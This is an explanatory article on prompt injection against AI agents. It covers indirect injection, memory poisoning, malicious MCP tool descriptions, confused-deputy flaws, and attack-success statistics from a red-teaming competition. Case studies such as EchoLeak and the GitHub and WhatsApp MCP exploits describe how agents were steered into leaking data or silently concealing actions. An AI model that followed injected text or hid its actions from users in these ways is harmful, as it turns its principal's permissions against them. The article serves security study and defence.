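# Prompt injection and multi-agent attacks on deployed AI agents

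## What an AI agent is and why text can take control of it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. It might send emails, edit files, browse the web or pay for things. It acts on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation whose task it is. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, uses much the same description but notes that the term's definition is not yet settled.

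People use agents largely to read things they would rather not read themselves, and this makes agents vulnerable. An attacker who can get an agent to read a piece of text, such as an email or a web page, can sometimes get it to follow that text as an instruction, against the principal's wishes and with the principal's permissions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is different from criminals using agents to attack other systems.

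### The agent loop

A user might ask an assistant with access to their email and calendar to summarise their inbox and book the meeting Dana wants. The language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open the mailbox itself. Developers therefore wrap it in an ordinary program, called the harness, which does everything else.

The harness first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools with a description of each, and the user's request. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to run a function, here one that fetches unread mail. The harness runs the function, appends the emails to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. In one email, Dana proposes a half-hour meeting on Thursday. The model's next tool call checks the calendar for Thursday, and the one after that creates the event. The model then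 writes the user a message with the summary and the time of the meeting. The loop stops because that message contains no tool call.

Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for Claude Code. In Anthropic's example, the agent fixes some failing tests in three rounds of tool calls, then writes a closing message. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of calls before it hands control back.

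Text also stays in the prompt. In Codex, each new prompt normally begins with the whole previous one, so an email that arrived in the first round is still there in the fortieth, unless the conversation has grown so long that the software has replaced it with a condensed version. The accumulated text influences what the agent does next. The agent checked Thursday's calendar, as the user wanted, because of Dana's email and not because a programmer had written a rule to do so.

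### Instructions and data in one sequence

Before the model processes a prompt, software converts it into tokens, integers that each stand for a word or part of one. The developer's rules, the user's request and Dana's email become parts of one long list. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that this list is the model's only input, so the real instructions have no separate channel.

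Special markers in the list show where each system message, user message or tool result begins. Developers intend their own instructions to rank above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns. Companies format tool results differently, but the intended ranking is the same. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) compares common interfaces and finds that OpenAI's give tool results their own type, while Anthropic's puts them in marked blocks inside user messages.

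An operating system enforces a ranking of this kind. For example, it always returns an error when a program tries to write to a file without permission. A language model has no such check. Its developers typically train it to favour the higher-ranked text when instructions conflict, which makes this behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations of commercial models in which this tendency proved brittle.

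Ye and colleagues have evidence about why. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which marker surrounded a passage. Because the wording was identical, the classifier could learn only from the markers' effect on the activations. When the model then read text phrased like a user's request but marked as tool output, the classifier mostly identified the text as the user's. The model therefore represents text that sounds like the user's in nearly the same way as text marked as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion between roles to 70% where it found the most.

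Success rose steeply with confusion in those 1,000 attempts, but this is only a correlation. The method also requires a model's internal activations, which outsiders can generally get only from models with downloadable weights. This makes it harder for them to measure how badly the leading closed models confuse roles.

### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

The name "prompt injection" reflects an early hope that the problem was a familiar one. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, the security company Preamble privately reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". That September, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed publicly that GPT-3, when asked to translate a passage, would instead follow an instruction in it. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection,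 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input, such as a username, into a line of SQL, so a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the username and supplies the username separately, so the database never interprets the username as part of the command, whatever characters it contains.

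Willison hoped for an equivalent interface with separate slots for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had two such slots, but injections through the data slot still worked. Within the week, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023, he had added a note to his original post calling the two-slot solution extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architectures of the time.

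The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the comparison with SQL injection dangerous in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that a database handles commands and values differently, so a fix can enforce that distinction, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Filters, special training and markings around untrusted text all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection, and he worries that experienced web developers will hear the word "injection" and assume that a patch exists.

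The comparison also fails because of the agent's work, more than its architecture. A database never has to act on what a username asks for, but the inbox assistant has to act on Dana's email because the user told it to. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) argues formally that a message "is not inherently an instruction or data", and that the same email can be inert in one context and amount to a directive in another. A model that tracked the origin of every token perfectly would be much harder to fool with a counterfeit user request, but it would still have to judge which of Dana's requests the user would want carried out.

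### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the agent. For example, a customer might talk a shop's service agent into a refund that its instructions forbid. Here the customer is the attacker and the shop is the principal. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions, called the injected text, in content that the agent will read while working for somebody else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it.

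Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that researchers had until then assumed the attacker was the person prompting the model. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on their own test applications, and listed possible consequences: data theft, fraud, injected text that persists in an assistant's memory, and injected text that spreads from mailbox to mailbox. Many of these were predictions at the time. The indirect form is the greater worry for agents because the victim only has to make an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary.

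People often confuse both forms with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own safety rules, for instance by explaining how to make a weapon. Willison (2024) objected to this and proposed that an attack counts as prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text together, a test reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. Usage still varies, and Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that OWASP's and MITRE's standard catalogues of AI threats file jailbreaking under prompt injection. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) treats them as the same failure at different levels, with user text overriding the developer's safety rules in a jailbreak and tool output overriding the user in an injection.

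The distinction matters when interpreting test results. A model can refuse every dangerous question in a jailbreak test and still follow an instruction to forward last month's invoices to a new address. That instruction contains nothing a safety filter would flag as harmful, and accountants send similar ones every day.

### Memory, other agents and the Model Context Protocol

Deployed agents usually have more parts than the simple loop, and each extra part is another way for text to get in. Many have memory, which means the harness saves notes from one session and puts them into the prompts of later ones. A note that Dana prefers Thursdays makes next month's scheduling easier, but if a note contains a stranger's injected text, that text also returns in later prompts, perhaps long after the user has deleted the email that carried it. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as a separate attack,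 memory poisoning.

Larger deployments divide the work among several agents that exchange messages or delegate tasks to one another, which is called a multi-agent system. For example, one agent might handle mail and another payments. An orchestrator, which can be an agent or an ordinary program, decides which agent acts next. The messages between agents are also text in a prompt. If the mail agent's report includes a sentence from a stranger's email, the payments agent receives that sentence from a component of its own system, with nothing to show where it came from.

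Developers once had to write a separate connection for every service an agent used. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered an open standard, known as MCP, to replace these connections. A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server, which offers a set of tools and a written description of each. Any application that supports the standard can connect to it. Adoption has been fast. The project's July 2026 release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, though one developer or automated build can download a kit many times.

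Whoever runs the server supplies both the tool descriptions and the results as text. The Model Context Protocol specification tells developers to treat descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and to get the user's consent before any tool runs. It also states that the protocol cannot enforce these principles. The July release tightened the rules on logins and access credentials, which is useful, but a correctly authenticated server can still return a document with injected text in it.

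### Inherited authority and the confused deputy

Injected text is more than a nuisance when an agent can do more than write summaries. The inbox assistant, for example, can send mail as the user because the user gave it that permission. An agent's inherited authority is the set of permissions it holds from its principal, and an attacker who steers the agent gains the use of them. The stranger who wrote the email needs neither access to the mailbox nor a stolen password, because the mail server receives a properly authorised request from the user's own assistant.

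Security engineers have known this pattern for decades. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user could not have done this alone. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence to write in the directory, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given write.

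Hardy proposed giving the program a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it, so that users could pass on only the authority they had. David C thinks this kind of fix is hard to apply to language models, which he calls "inherently confusable" deputies. He writes that designers should assume a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. He likes a rule from an exchange between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, the rule would remove the inbox assistant's access to the calendar as soon as it opened Dana's email, so it couldn't book the meeting. Most of the difficulty in defending agents comes from similar trade-offs between security and usefulness.

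### Three threats

Prompt injection, direct or indirect, is the first of three threats to deployed agents and usually the way into the other two.

Attacks through other agents use one agent to reach or mislead another. The attacker may manipulate the orchestrator's choice of the next agent or tool (control-flow hijacking), inject text that makes each agent pass it on to others (an agent worm), or run several identities that pose as independent parties (a Sybil attack).

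Economic exfiltration means taking money, goods or paid computing resources through an agent. The term is not settled, and security catalogues generally use "exfiltration" only for data. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers sensitive information that leaves through an agent's tools, and does not mention money. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) recorded the harm as "Economic/Property" when hidden text on web pages led agents to make fraudulent payments. The broader term is useful because fraudulent payments and theft of computing time can both happen through tool calls that the agent had permission to make and that the principal pays for.

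The three overlap because injection is a method of attack, a second agent is a route an attack can take, and lost money is a result. A single email could involve all three.

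## How an indirect prompt injection works, step by step

An indirect prompt injection has five stages, and the attack stops if any of them fails. First, the attacker places text where an agent will read it. Second, the agent retrieves the text. Third, the model treats the text as part of its task. Fourth, a tool call runs with the agent's inherited permissions. Fifth, the call sends data out of the system or changes something in it.

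An attacker can usually place the text easily. An inbox accepts mail from anyone who knows the address, and outsiders can generally file bug reports on a public software project. Whether the agent then retrieves the text is less certain. An agent that reads the whole inbox every morning will reach a stranger's email, but one that searches for material relevant to a question will reach it only if the search software ranks it as relevant.

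The text must then get past any filter in front of the model, and the model must act on it. The same email might redirect an agent on one run and have no effect on the next. The agent also needs a tool that can do what the attacker wants, permission to use it, and the user's approval if the harness requires it. An assistant with read-only access to a calendar can't delete a meeting, even if it tries to follow the injected instructions.

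The last step depends on the attacker's aim. Stolen data has to reach a place the attacker can see, such as a web server's logs or a public page. If the aim is deletion, the attack is complete as soon as the tool call has run.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's mail, files and chats and adding what it finds to the prompt, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, privately showed Microsoft that a single email from outside the organisation could make Copilot leak this material. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

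Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could email an employee. Getting Copilot to retrieve the email was harder, because a short message on one subject would match few of the employee's questions. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email covering many routine office topics, so that it would match more of them. The researchers didn't know what search software Copilot used, but the approach worked in their tests.

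Microsoft screened incoming content with a classifier trained to spot injected text. The email read like ordinary instructions to the employee who received it, and the classifier let it through. Ravia thinks such emails are inherently hard, but not impossible, to detect, and says good examples of real injections for training classifiers are scarce.

Once a question had brought the email into the prompt, Copilot followed the email's instructions and picked out the most sensitive material in the prompt, which could include internal documents and earlier conversation. Copilot had legitimate access to this material because it was working for an employee who did. Ravia calls the flaw an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to a program with few privileges using a more privileged one to reach protected files,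 which is close to what happened to Hardy's compiler.

Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so the data had to leave through the answer on the employee's screen. The injected text made Copilot write the data into a web address inside that answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but its filter missed some ways of writing them. The employee would still have had to click a link, so Aim Labs used an image, which a browser loads automatically. The browser loaded images only from approved domains. One of these domains hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request, and that service sent the data to the researchers' server.

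Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim never has to open the email or follow a link, though the victim still has to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. Ravia writes that, to Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the leak.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that repairs had begun by April 2025 and that Microsoft deployed a full fix on its own servers in May. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June. Customers needed to do nothing, and there was no evidence of malicious use, according to The Hacker News (*Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*). *EchoLeak* mentions two changes: Copilot now strips the overlooked kinds of link and image from incoming content, and organisations reportedly gained options to keep external messages out of Copilot in some contexts.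 Both changes limit what an attacker can get into the prompt, but neither makes the model better at judging whose instructions to follow.

Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. That description seems too strong, since neither Aim Labs nor Microsoft knew of any use outside the researchers' own tests.

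It also had a close predecessor, a Copilot flaw from February 2024. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how an email made the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the victim then had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. A later attack, ShadowLeak, used an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a connected Gmail account and visit an address containing the data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that this request came from the agent's own servers, so an employer monitoring its staff's computers might not see it. The flaw was fixed in early August 2025, about two months after it was reported.

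### Where the text gets in

Email is one of several entry points, and they differ in who can write to them and in what brings the text into a prompt.

| Entry point | Who can write there | What brings the text into the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Anyone who can publish or edit a page | The agent visits the page |
| Email, calendar invitation or chat message | Anyone with the victim's address or number | The agent checks messages, or a search returns one |
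| Code repository | Anyone who can file an issue or publish code | The agent reads the issue or reviews the code |
| Tool description | Whoever runs the MCP server | The harness loads it along with the tool |
| Agent memory | The agent, which may copy from any of the above | The harness loads or retrieves it in later sessions |

An attacker who hides instructions in a web page has to guess which pages people will ask their agents to read. The security company PromptArmor chose an integration guide, which a programmer might give a coding agent when connecting two products. Willison describes how text in a tiny font on that page led Google's Antigravity coding tool to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace, then send them out by opening a malicious site in a browser.

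An attacker can choose the victim by sending the injection in a message. In August 2026, CTech reported on demonstrations by the security company Zenity. In one, an email led Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, to extract Gmail data and share the user's Google Drive with the attacker. In another, a calendar invitation gave the researchers access to local files and a password manager account through Perplexity's Comet browser.

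Code repositories pose a risk because one account often holds both public projects, where strangers can post, and private ones. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a user has connected an agent to GitHub's official MCP server. An outsider files an issue (a bug report or request) containing injected instructions on the user's public project, and the user then asks the agent to look at the open issues. In the demonstration, Claude 4 Opus read the injected instructions, opened the user's private repositories and copied details from them into a proposed change on the public project, where anyone could read it. The details included the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

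Nobody had tampered with any of the tools. Invariant Labs argued that the flaw was in how the whole system fitted together, so GitHub could not fix it alone. It recommended giving agents access only to the repositories they need and restricting each session to one repository. (The company sold software for enforcing such rules.) GitHub (2025) announced in August that its server would scan tool calls to public repositories and by default block any that contained an exposed secret. That should help with leaked passwords and access keys, but a salary would probably get through because it doesn't look like a credential.

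An attacker can also target the machine the agent runs on. In July 2026, researchers at the AI Now Institute demonstrated this with an attack called Friendly Fire. They put a note in a code library's README, the file that introduces a project, recommending what looked like a routine security check. According to the newsletter openmatter, in *Industry Updates*, Claude Code and Codex ran the check when asked to review the library in autonomous mode, and it launched a hidden program. The same text worked on four models from two companies. The user had asked for a security review, so running the check looked like part of the task.

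Tool descriptions differ from all of these because the harness loads them automatically, so nobody has to send the agent to read them. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) connected an agent to a trustworthy WhatsApp server and to a second server that the researchers controlled. The second server offered a trivial tool with a harmless description, which the user approved. The next time the server started, it replaced that description with one containing instructions about how to use WhatsApp. When the agent next sent a message, it sent the user's chat history to the attacker through WhatsApp.

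Running the trivial tool in isolation would have made no difference, because the agent never called it. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help either, because the agent reads messages after decryption. Some applications showed users a tool's description when they installed the tool, but did not tell them when the description changed. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) gives an example of a tool description that has no effect until the user types a common phrase. The model then forwards the whole conversation.

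Two days after publishing the WhatsApp attack, Invariant Labs added a version that required only a message to the victim's number, with no malicious server. It leaked the user's contacts, but the researchers had to rework the message's text and found this version somewhat harder to carry out. They suggest that models may give tool results less weight than tool descriptions, perhaps because they are trained to rank instructions by source. That explanation fits the intended ranking, in which tool results come last, but it is a guess based on one pair of demonstrations.

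### Approval boxes and a forged click

Many harnesses ask the user to approve a tool call before it runs, which should stop most of these attacks but can fail when the user doesn't see or check the full call. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the approval box showed an unfamiliar phone number in place of a contact's name, and what seemed to be a short greeting. The stolen chats were further along the same line, visible only if the user scrolled sideways. In the GitHub case, Claude Desktop asked for approval by default, but Invariant Labs observed that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking individual actions.

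Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that had broken AI agents in about ten days in July 2026. One of them, Manifold Security, found that another browser extension could start tasks in Claude for Chrome without the user. According to The Hacker News (2026), Claude for Chrome starts a task when the user clicks a certain button on the claude.ai website, but it did not check whether a person or a script had produced the click. An extension that could run scripts on that site could therefore forge the click and start any of nine built-in tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document and its comments.

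In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran silently. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode.

Anthropic introduced the list of nine tasks in May 2026, after the security company LayerX showed in April that an extension could control the assistant. The list stopped outside callers from supplying their own prompts. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* notes that this limited which tasks callers could request, but not who could request them. Manifold reported the forged click on 21 May, and Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem. The Hacker News unpacked the version released on 7 July and found that it still had the flaw, which remained unpatched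 as of 14 July.

Manifold classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection. The label fits loosely, because the attacker supplies no text and only picks from prompts that Anthropic wrote. "Confused deputy", LayerX's term for the April flaw, describes it better. The forged click lets the attacker use some of the agent's inherited authority even though the model makes no mistake, and the flaw was the same whether the extension ran Opus, Sonnet or Fable. The flaw is also far easier to fix than a true injection. The researchers say one line of code to reject scripted clicks would be enough.

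### Memory and configuration files

If an agent saves injected text as a note in its memory, the text persists even after the original email or web page is gone, because the agent now works from its own copy. The note may not show where the text came from, in which case the agent later treats a stranger's claim as something it already knows.

How often a planted note re-enters the prompt depends on how the agent stores it. OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs continuously, keeps its memory and configuration in text files. Some hold the agent's role, its rules and the user's profile, and another holds facts it has learned. According to a summary by Failure First, OpenClaw loads these files into the prompt at every session and updates the file of learned facts by itself. Other agents keep notes in a database and retrieve only those that resemble the current request, so a planted note has no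 effect until the user asks about something related. A planted rule can affect more of an agent's behavior than a planted fact. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that rules in long-term memory can gradually shift an agent's goals.

In its 2024 post *ChatGPT*, the security blog Embrace The Red explored how an attacker could plant false memories in ChatGPT through connected apps, uploaded documents or web browsing. The Hacker News (2025) described a similar attack through a website that the user asks ChatGPT to summarise.

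*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) divides such attacks into two phases, injection and activation. In its example, an attacker emails the user to say that a colleague has a new address, and the agent saves it. Later the user asks the agent to write to that colleague, and the message goes to the attacker. The two phases can fail separately. In the paper's experiments, agents stored the planted text about 98% of the time, but it later changed their behaviour only about 60% of the time.

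The false address stretches the definition of prompt injection because it is a statement, not an instruction. A filter that looks for commands would be unlikely to flag it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a systematic study of memory poisoning, found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover these attacks. ITPro reports similar examples from the security company Forcepoint, including a fake supplier or support contact that an agent presents as fact months later.

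In July 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues set a harder test in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. Their attacker sends one email, can't see what the agent does with it, and doesn't know which model the agent uses. The attack succeeds only if the email makes the agent save a false memory without telling the user, and that memory affects what the agent does in a later session. The silence matters because agents usually report what they have done, and a user who read "I've updated your preferences" could undo the change.

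Earlier tests often skipped part of this sequence, such as by starting with an already corrupted memory. Zhang and colleagues built 108 cases around a working mail server. In each case, the agent processes an inbox containing ordinary emails and one hostile one, then answers a related question in a new session. The team trained a model to write the hostile emails. Its emails succeeded in most of the cases reserved for testing, against both OpenClaw and an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software.

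The team assumes that users don't watch the agent's tool calls or read its memory. This seems realistic for most people. Personal agents often check the inbox on a schedule while the user is away, and notify the user only if something meets a condition the user has set. OpenClaw's files are readable, but inspecting a memory database may require special queries. Some agents can display their tool calls, but few people would keep reading a log that grows day and night.

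A test of an agent with memory also has to cover later sessions, because a test that ended with the first could find nothing wrong. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) observes that the attacker at first has to hijack only the tool call that writes the memory. The harm comes later, when the agent handles files, runs code or uses other tools for an unrelated request. *MemoryDojo* (2026) therefore treats a test as a series of sessions. The attacker can alter something the agent reads in one session, but not the user's requests, the memory software or any later tool result. The test then checks whether the agent's actions or answer in a given session carry out the attacker's goal.

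### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) argues that an agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside.

These three conditions predict theft well because an injection can steal data only when there is something to steal, a way for the attacker's text to get in, and a way for the data to get out. If one is missing, the theft fails even if the model follows every word of the injected text. A reviewer can therefore check an agent by listing what its tools can do, without measuring how often the model resists.

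The cases above fit this pattern. Copilot could read internal files and outside email, and the image gave it a way to send data out. In the WhatsApp attack, the data left through the same app that held it. Willison noted at the time, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, that GitHub's server combined all three properties in one set of tools. He also lists 14 earlier cases from April 2023 to February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Grok.

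Vendors promptly fixed almost all of the cases that Willison lists, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. The ability to send data out is often the easiest capability to give up, since people use these products to read private data and outside content together. But it can be hard to find every route, because any tool that can load an image, call a web service or show the user a link can send data out. A vendor also can't block a route that the user has added by connecting another company's tool, which MCP makes easy.

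Memory complicates the check because the three properties can be spread across sessions, so checking each session alone could miss the danger. For example, an agent might read a hostile web page on Monday, when it has no access to private data, and save a note that affects how it handles confidential files on Friday.

The trifecta's larger gap is harm that doesn't involve sending data anywhere. Security engineers usually distinguish between confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it correct) and availability (keeping it usable), and *Trust No AI* sorts prompt injections the same way. The trifecta deals with confidentiality. To delete files or make a payment, an attacker needs only a way to get text into the agent and a tool that can do the damage. The Friendly Fire demonstration needed no private data, because running the hidden program was already harmful. Torres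 and colleagues also include attacks that only make an agent give wrong answers.

Willison gives the example of an email with instructions for an assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages to a stranger and then delete them from the inbox. Removing the assistant's ability to send anything would prevent the theft and leave the assistant with only two of the three properties, but it could still follow the instruction to delete the messages.

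## How often injections succeed in tests and in real attacks

It is hard to say how often injections work in general, because published figures vary widely, even for a single model. VentureBeat reported on two of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The attack never worked in one test, while in the other an attacker who could try 200 times got through 78.6% of the time.

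### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate divides successes by attempts, but testers define both differently. A team might count a success as soon as the agent makes the harmful tool call. If it also requires that the agent's reply give the user no hint of the call, the same agent gets a lower rate. Some teams divide by scenarios instead of individual attempts and count a scenario as broken if any of 100 attempts worked, which produces a much higher rate.

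The success rate also depends on who is attacking and what the agent is doing. An adaptive attack, in which a person reads each response and revises the next attempt, is a stronger test than replaying a fixed list of old attacks. Injected text is more likely to succeed in tasks that involve acting on emails, such as booking meetings, than in tasks that never depend on anyone's requests.

Safeguards outside the model, such as filters, also affect the success rate. With Anthropic's safeguards switched on, the rate for Opus 4.6 fell from 78.6% to 57.1%. Two rates are comparable only if their publishers state the attacker, the task, the number of attempts and the safeguards.

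AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, fixes many of these conditions in software. It gives an agent ordinary tasks in a simulated environment, with tools such as an email client and a bank account, and plants an attacker's instructions in what the tools return. Code then checks whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's. The check on the user's task is needed because an agent that ignored everything it read would resist every injection but be useless.

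Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, point out that AgentDojo does not cover coding agents or agents that operate a screen, and does not test whether an attack stays hidden from the user. Their own test covers all three.

### 272,000 attempts against 13 models

The data come from a three-week competition run by Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, with support from several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. In total, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

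Each of the 41 scenarios began with the agent partway through a job and let the attacker write one piece of the content the agent would read, such as the body of an email or a comment in a source file. In one scenario, the user asks for any urgent emails. The attacker controls a marketing email in the inbox and must make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The researchers chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's real work.

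In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the specified action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply concealed it. The other nine scenarios used only one of these checks. The researchers required concealment because users tend to read only the final reply.

This requirement makes the headline rates lower than the rates of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the second check, so its headline rate was 8.5%, the highest in the competition. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. Only about a quarter of its harmful actions came with a reply that passed the second check, so it must have taken such actions in roughly 2% of attempts. A careful user might have noticed something odd in the other replies, but only after the agent had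 acted.

Even a model with a low average attack success rate was vulnerable in some scenarios. Participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, which exclude four from a trial round. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Across the 13 models, higher scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, correlated only weakly with lower attack success rates (r = −0.31). The correlation was not statistically significant, though 13 models are too few to rule out a real effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think that a company's training methods matter more than capability. The Claude and GPT families resisted attacks best, and within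 the Claude family the more capable models did better.

Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools, such as email or shopping functions (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen with mouse and keyboard (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Coding agents may not be inherently safer, though. Their scenarios came from transcripts of real sessions, whereas a language model simulated some of the tools in other scenarios. The researchers suspect that models resist better when a situation resembles their safety training. If so, more realistic versions of the other scenarios might have had lower rates too. The order also varied by model. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded more often when it operated a screen (16.2%) than when it called tools (8.9%).

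Anthropic, whose models performed best, proposed the competition, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped write the paper. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, so attackers could not easily have favoured a particular company. Most models also faced a similar number of participants, between 130 and 160.

The participants had advantages that most real attackers lack. They saw the whole conversation leading up to their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas Aim Labs did not know what search software Copilot used. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off their filters, and they disabled extended reasoning on most of the models. The researchers therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That seems too strong, because the rates average over everyone who took part, including beginners.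 A few skilled participants had an outsized influence on the results, and an attacker as good as they were could do better than the average.

### Attacks that work on several models

The researchers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on the 13 models and two others. Models that cannot process images skipped the screen-based scenarios. Each attack had already worked on at least one model, so the success rates were much higher than in the competition. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5.

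Attacks that broke the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, a small sample, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Practising on a weak model with downloadable weights would therefore probably not help an attacker much against the strongest closed models.

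One participant's template, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A company therefore can't assume that an unusual task will protect its agent. Most attacks also did not depend on one especially effective strategy. Of the 27 strategies the researchers identified, the most successful was text written to look like the agent's own reasoning, which worked 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. This result fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer where text comes from partly from how it sounds.

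A successful attack did not always work again on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the repeats succeeded. A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that an agent can resist an attack.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can often try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

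1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.5%, the lowest rate in the competition, 100 attempts give about a 39% chance of at least one success.

Real attempts are not independent, and an average success rate can hide a few very easy scenarios among many hard ones. Suppose the average across 100 scenarios is 0.5%. If every scenario has a 0.5% rate, 100 attempts at each will succeed at least once in about 39 of them. If one scenario has a 50% rate and the other 99 have a rate of zero, the average is the same, but the attempts will succeed in only that one scenario. An attacker who knows which scenario is vulnerable will need about two tries.

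The competition results for Opus 4.5 suggest that injections were more likely to succeed in some scenarios than in others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against it across 37 scenarios, or about 320 per scenario if spread evenly. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, only about seven scenarios would be expected to have no successful injections, but 24 had none.

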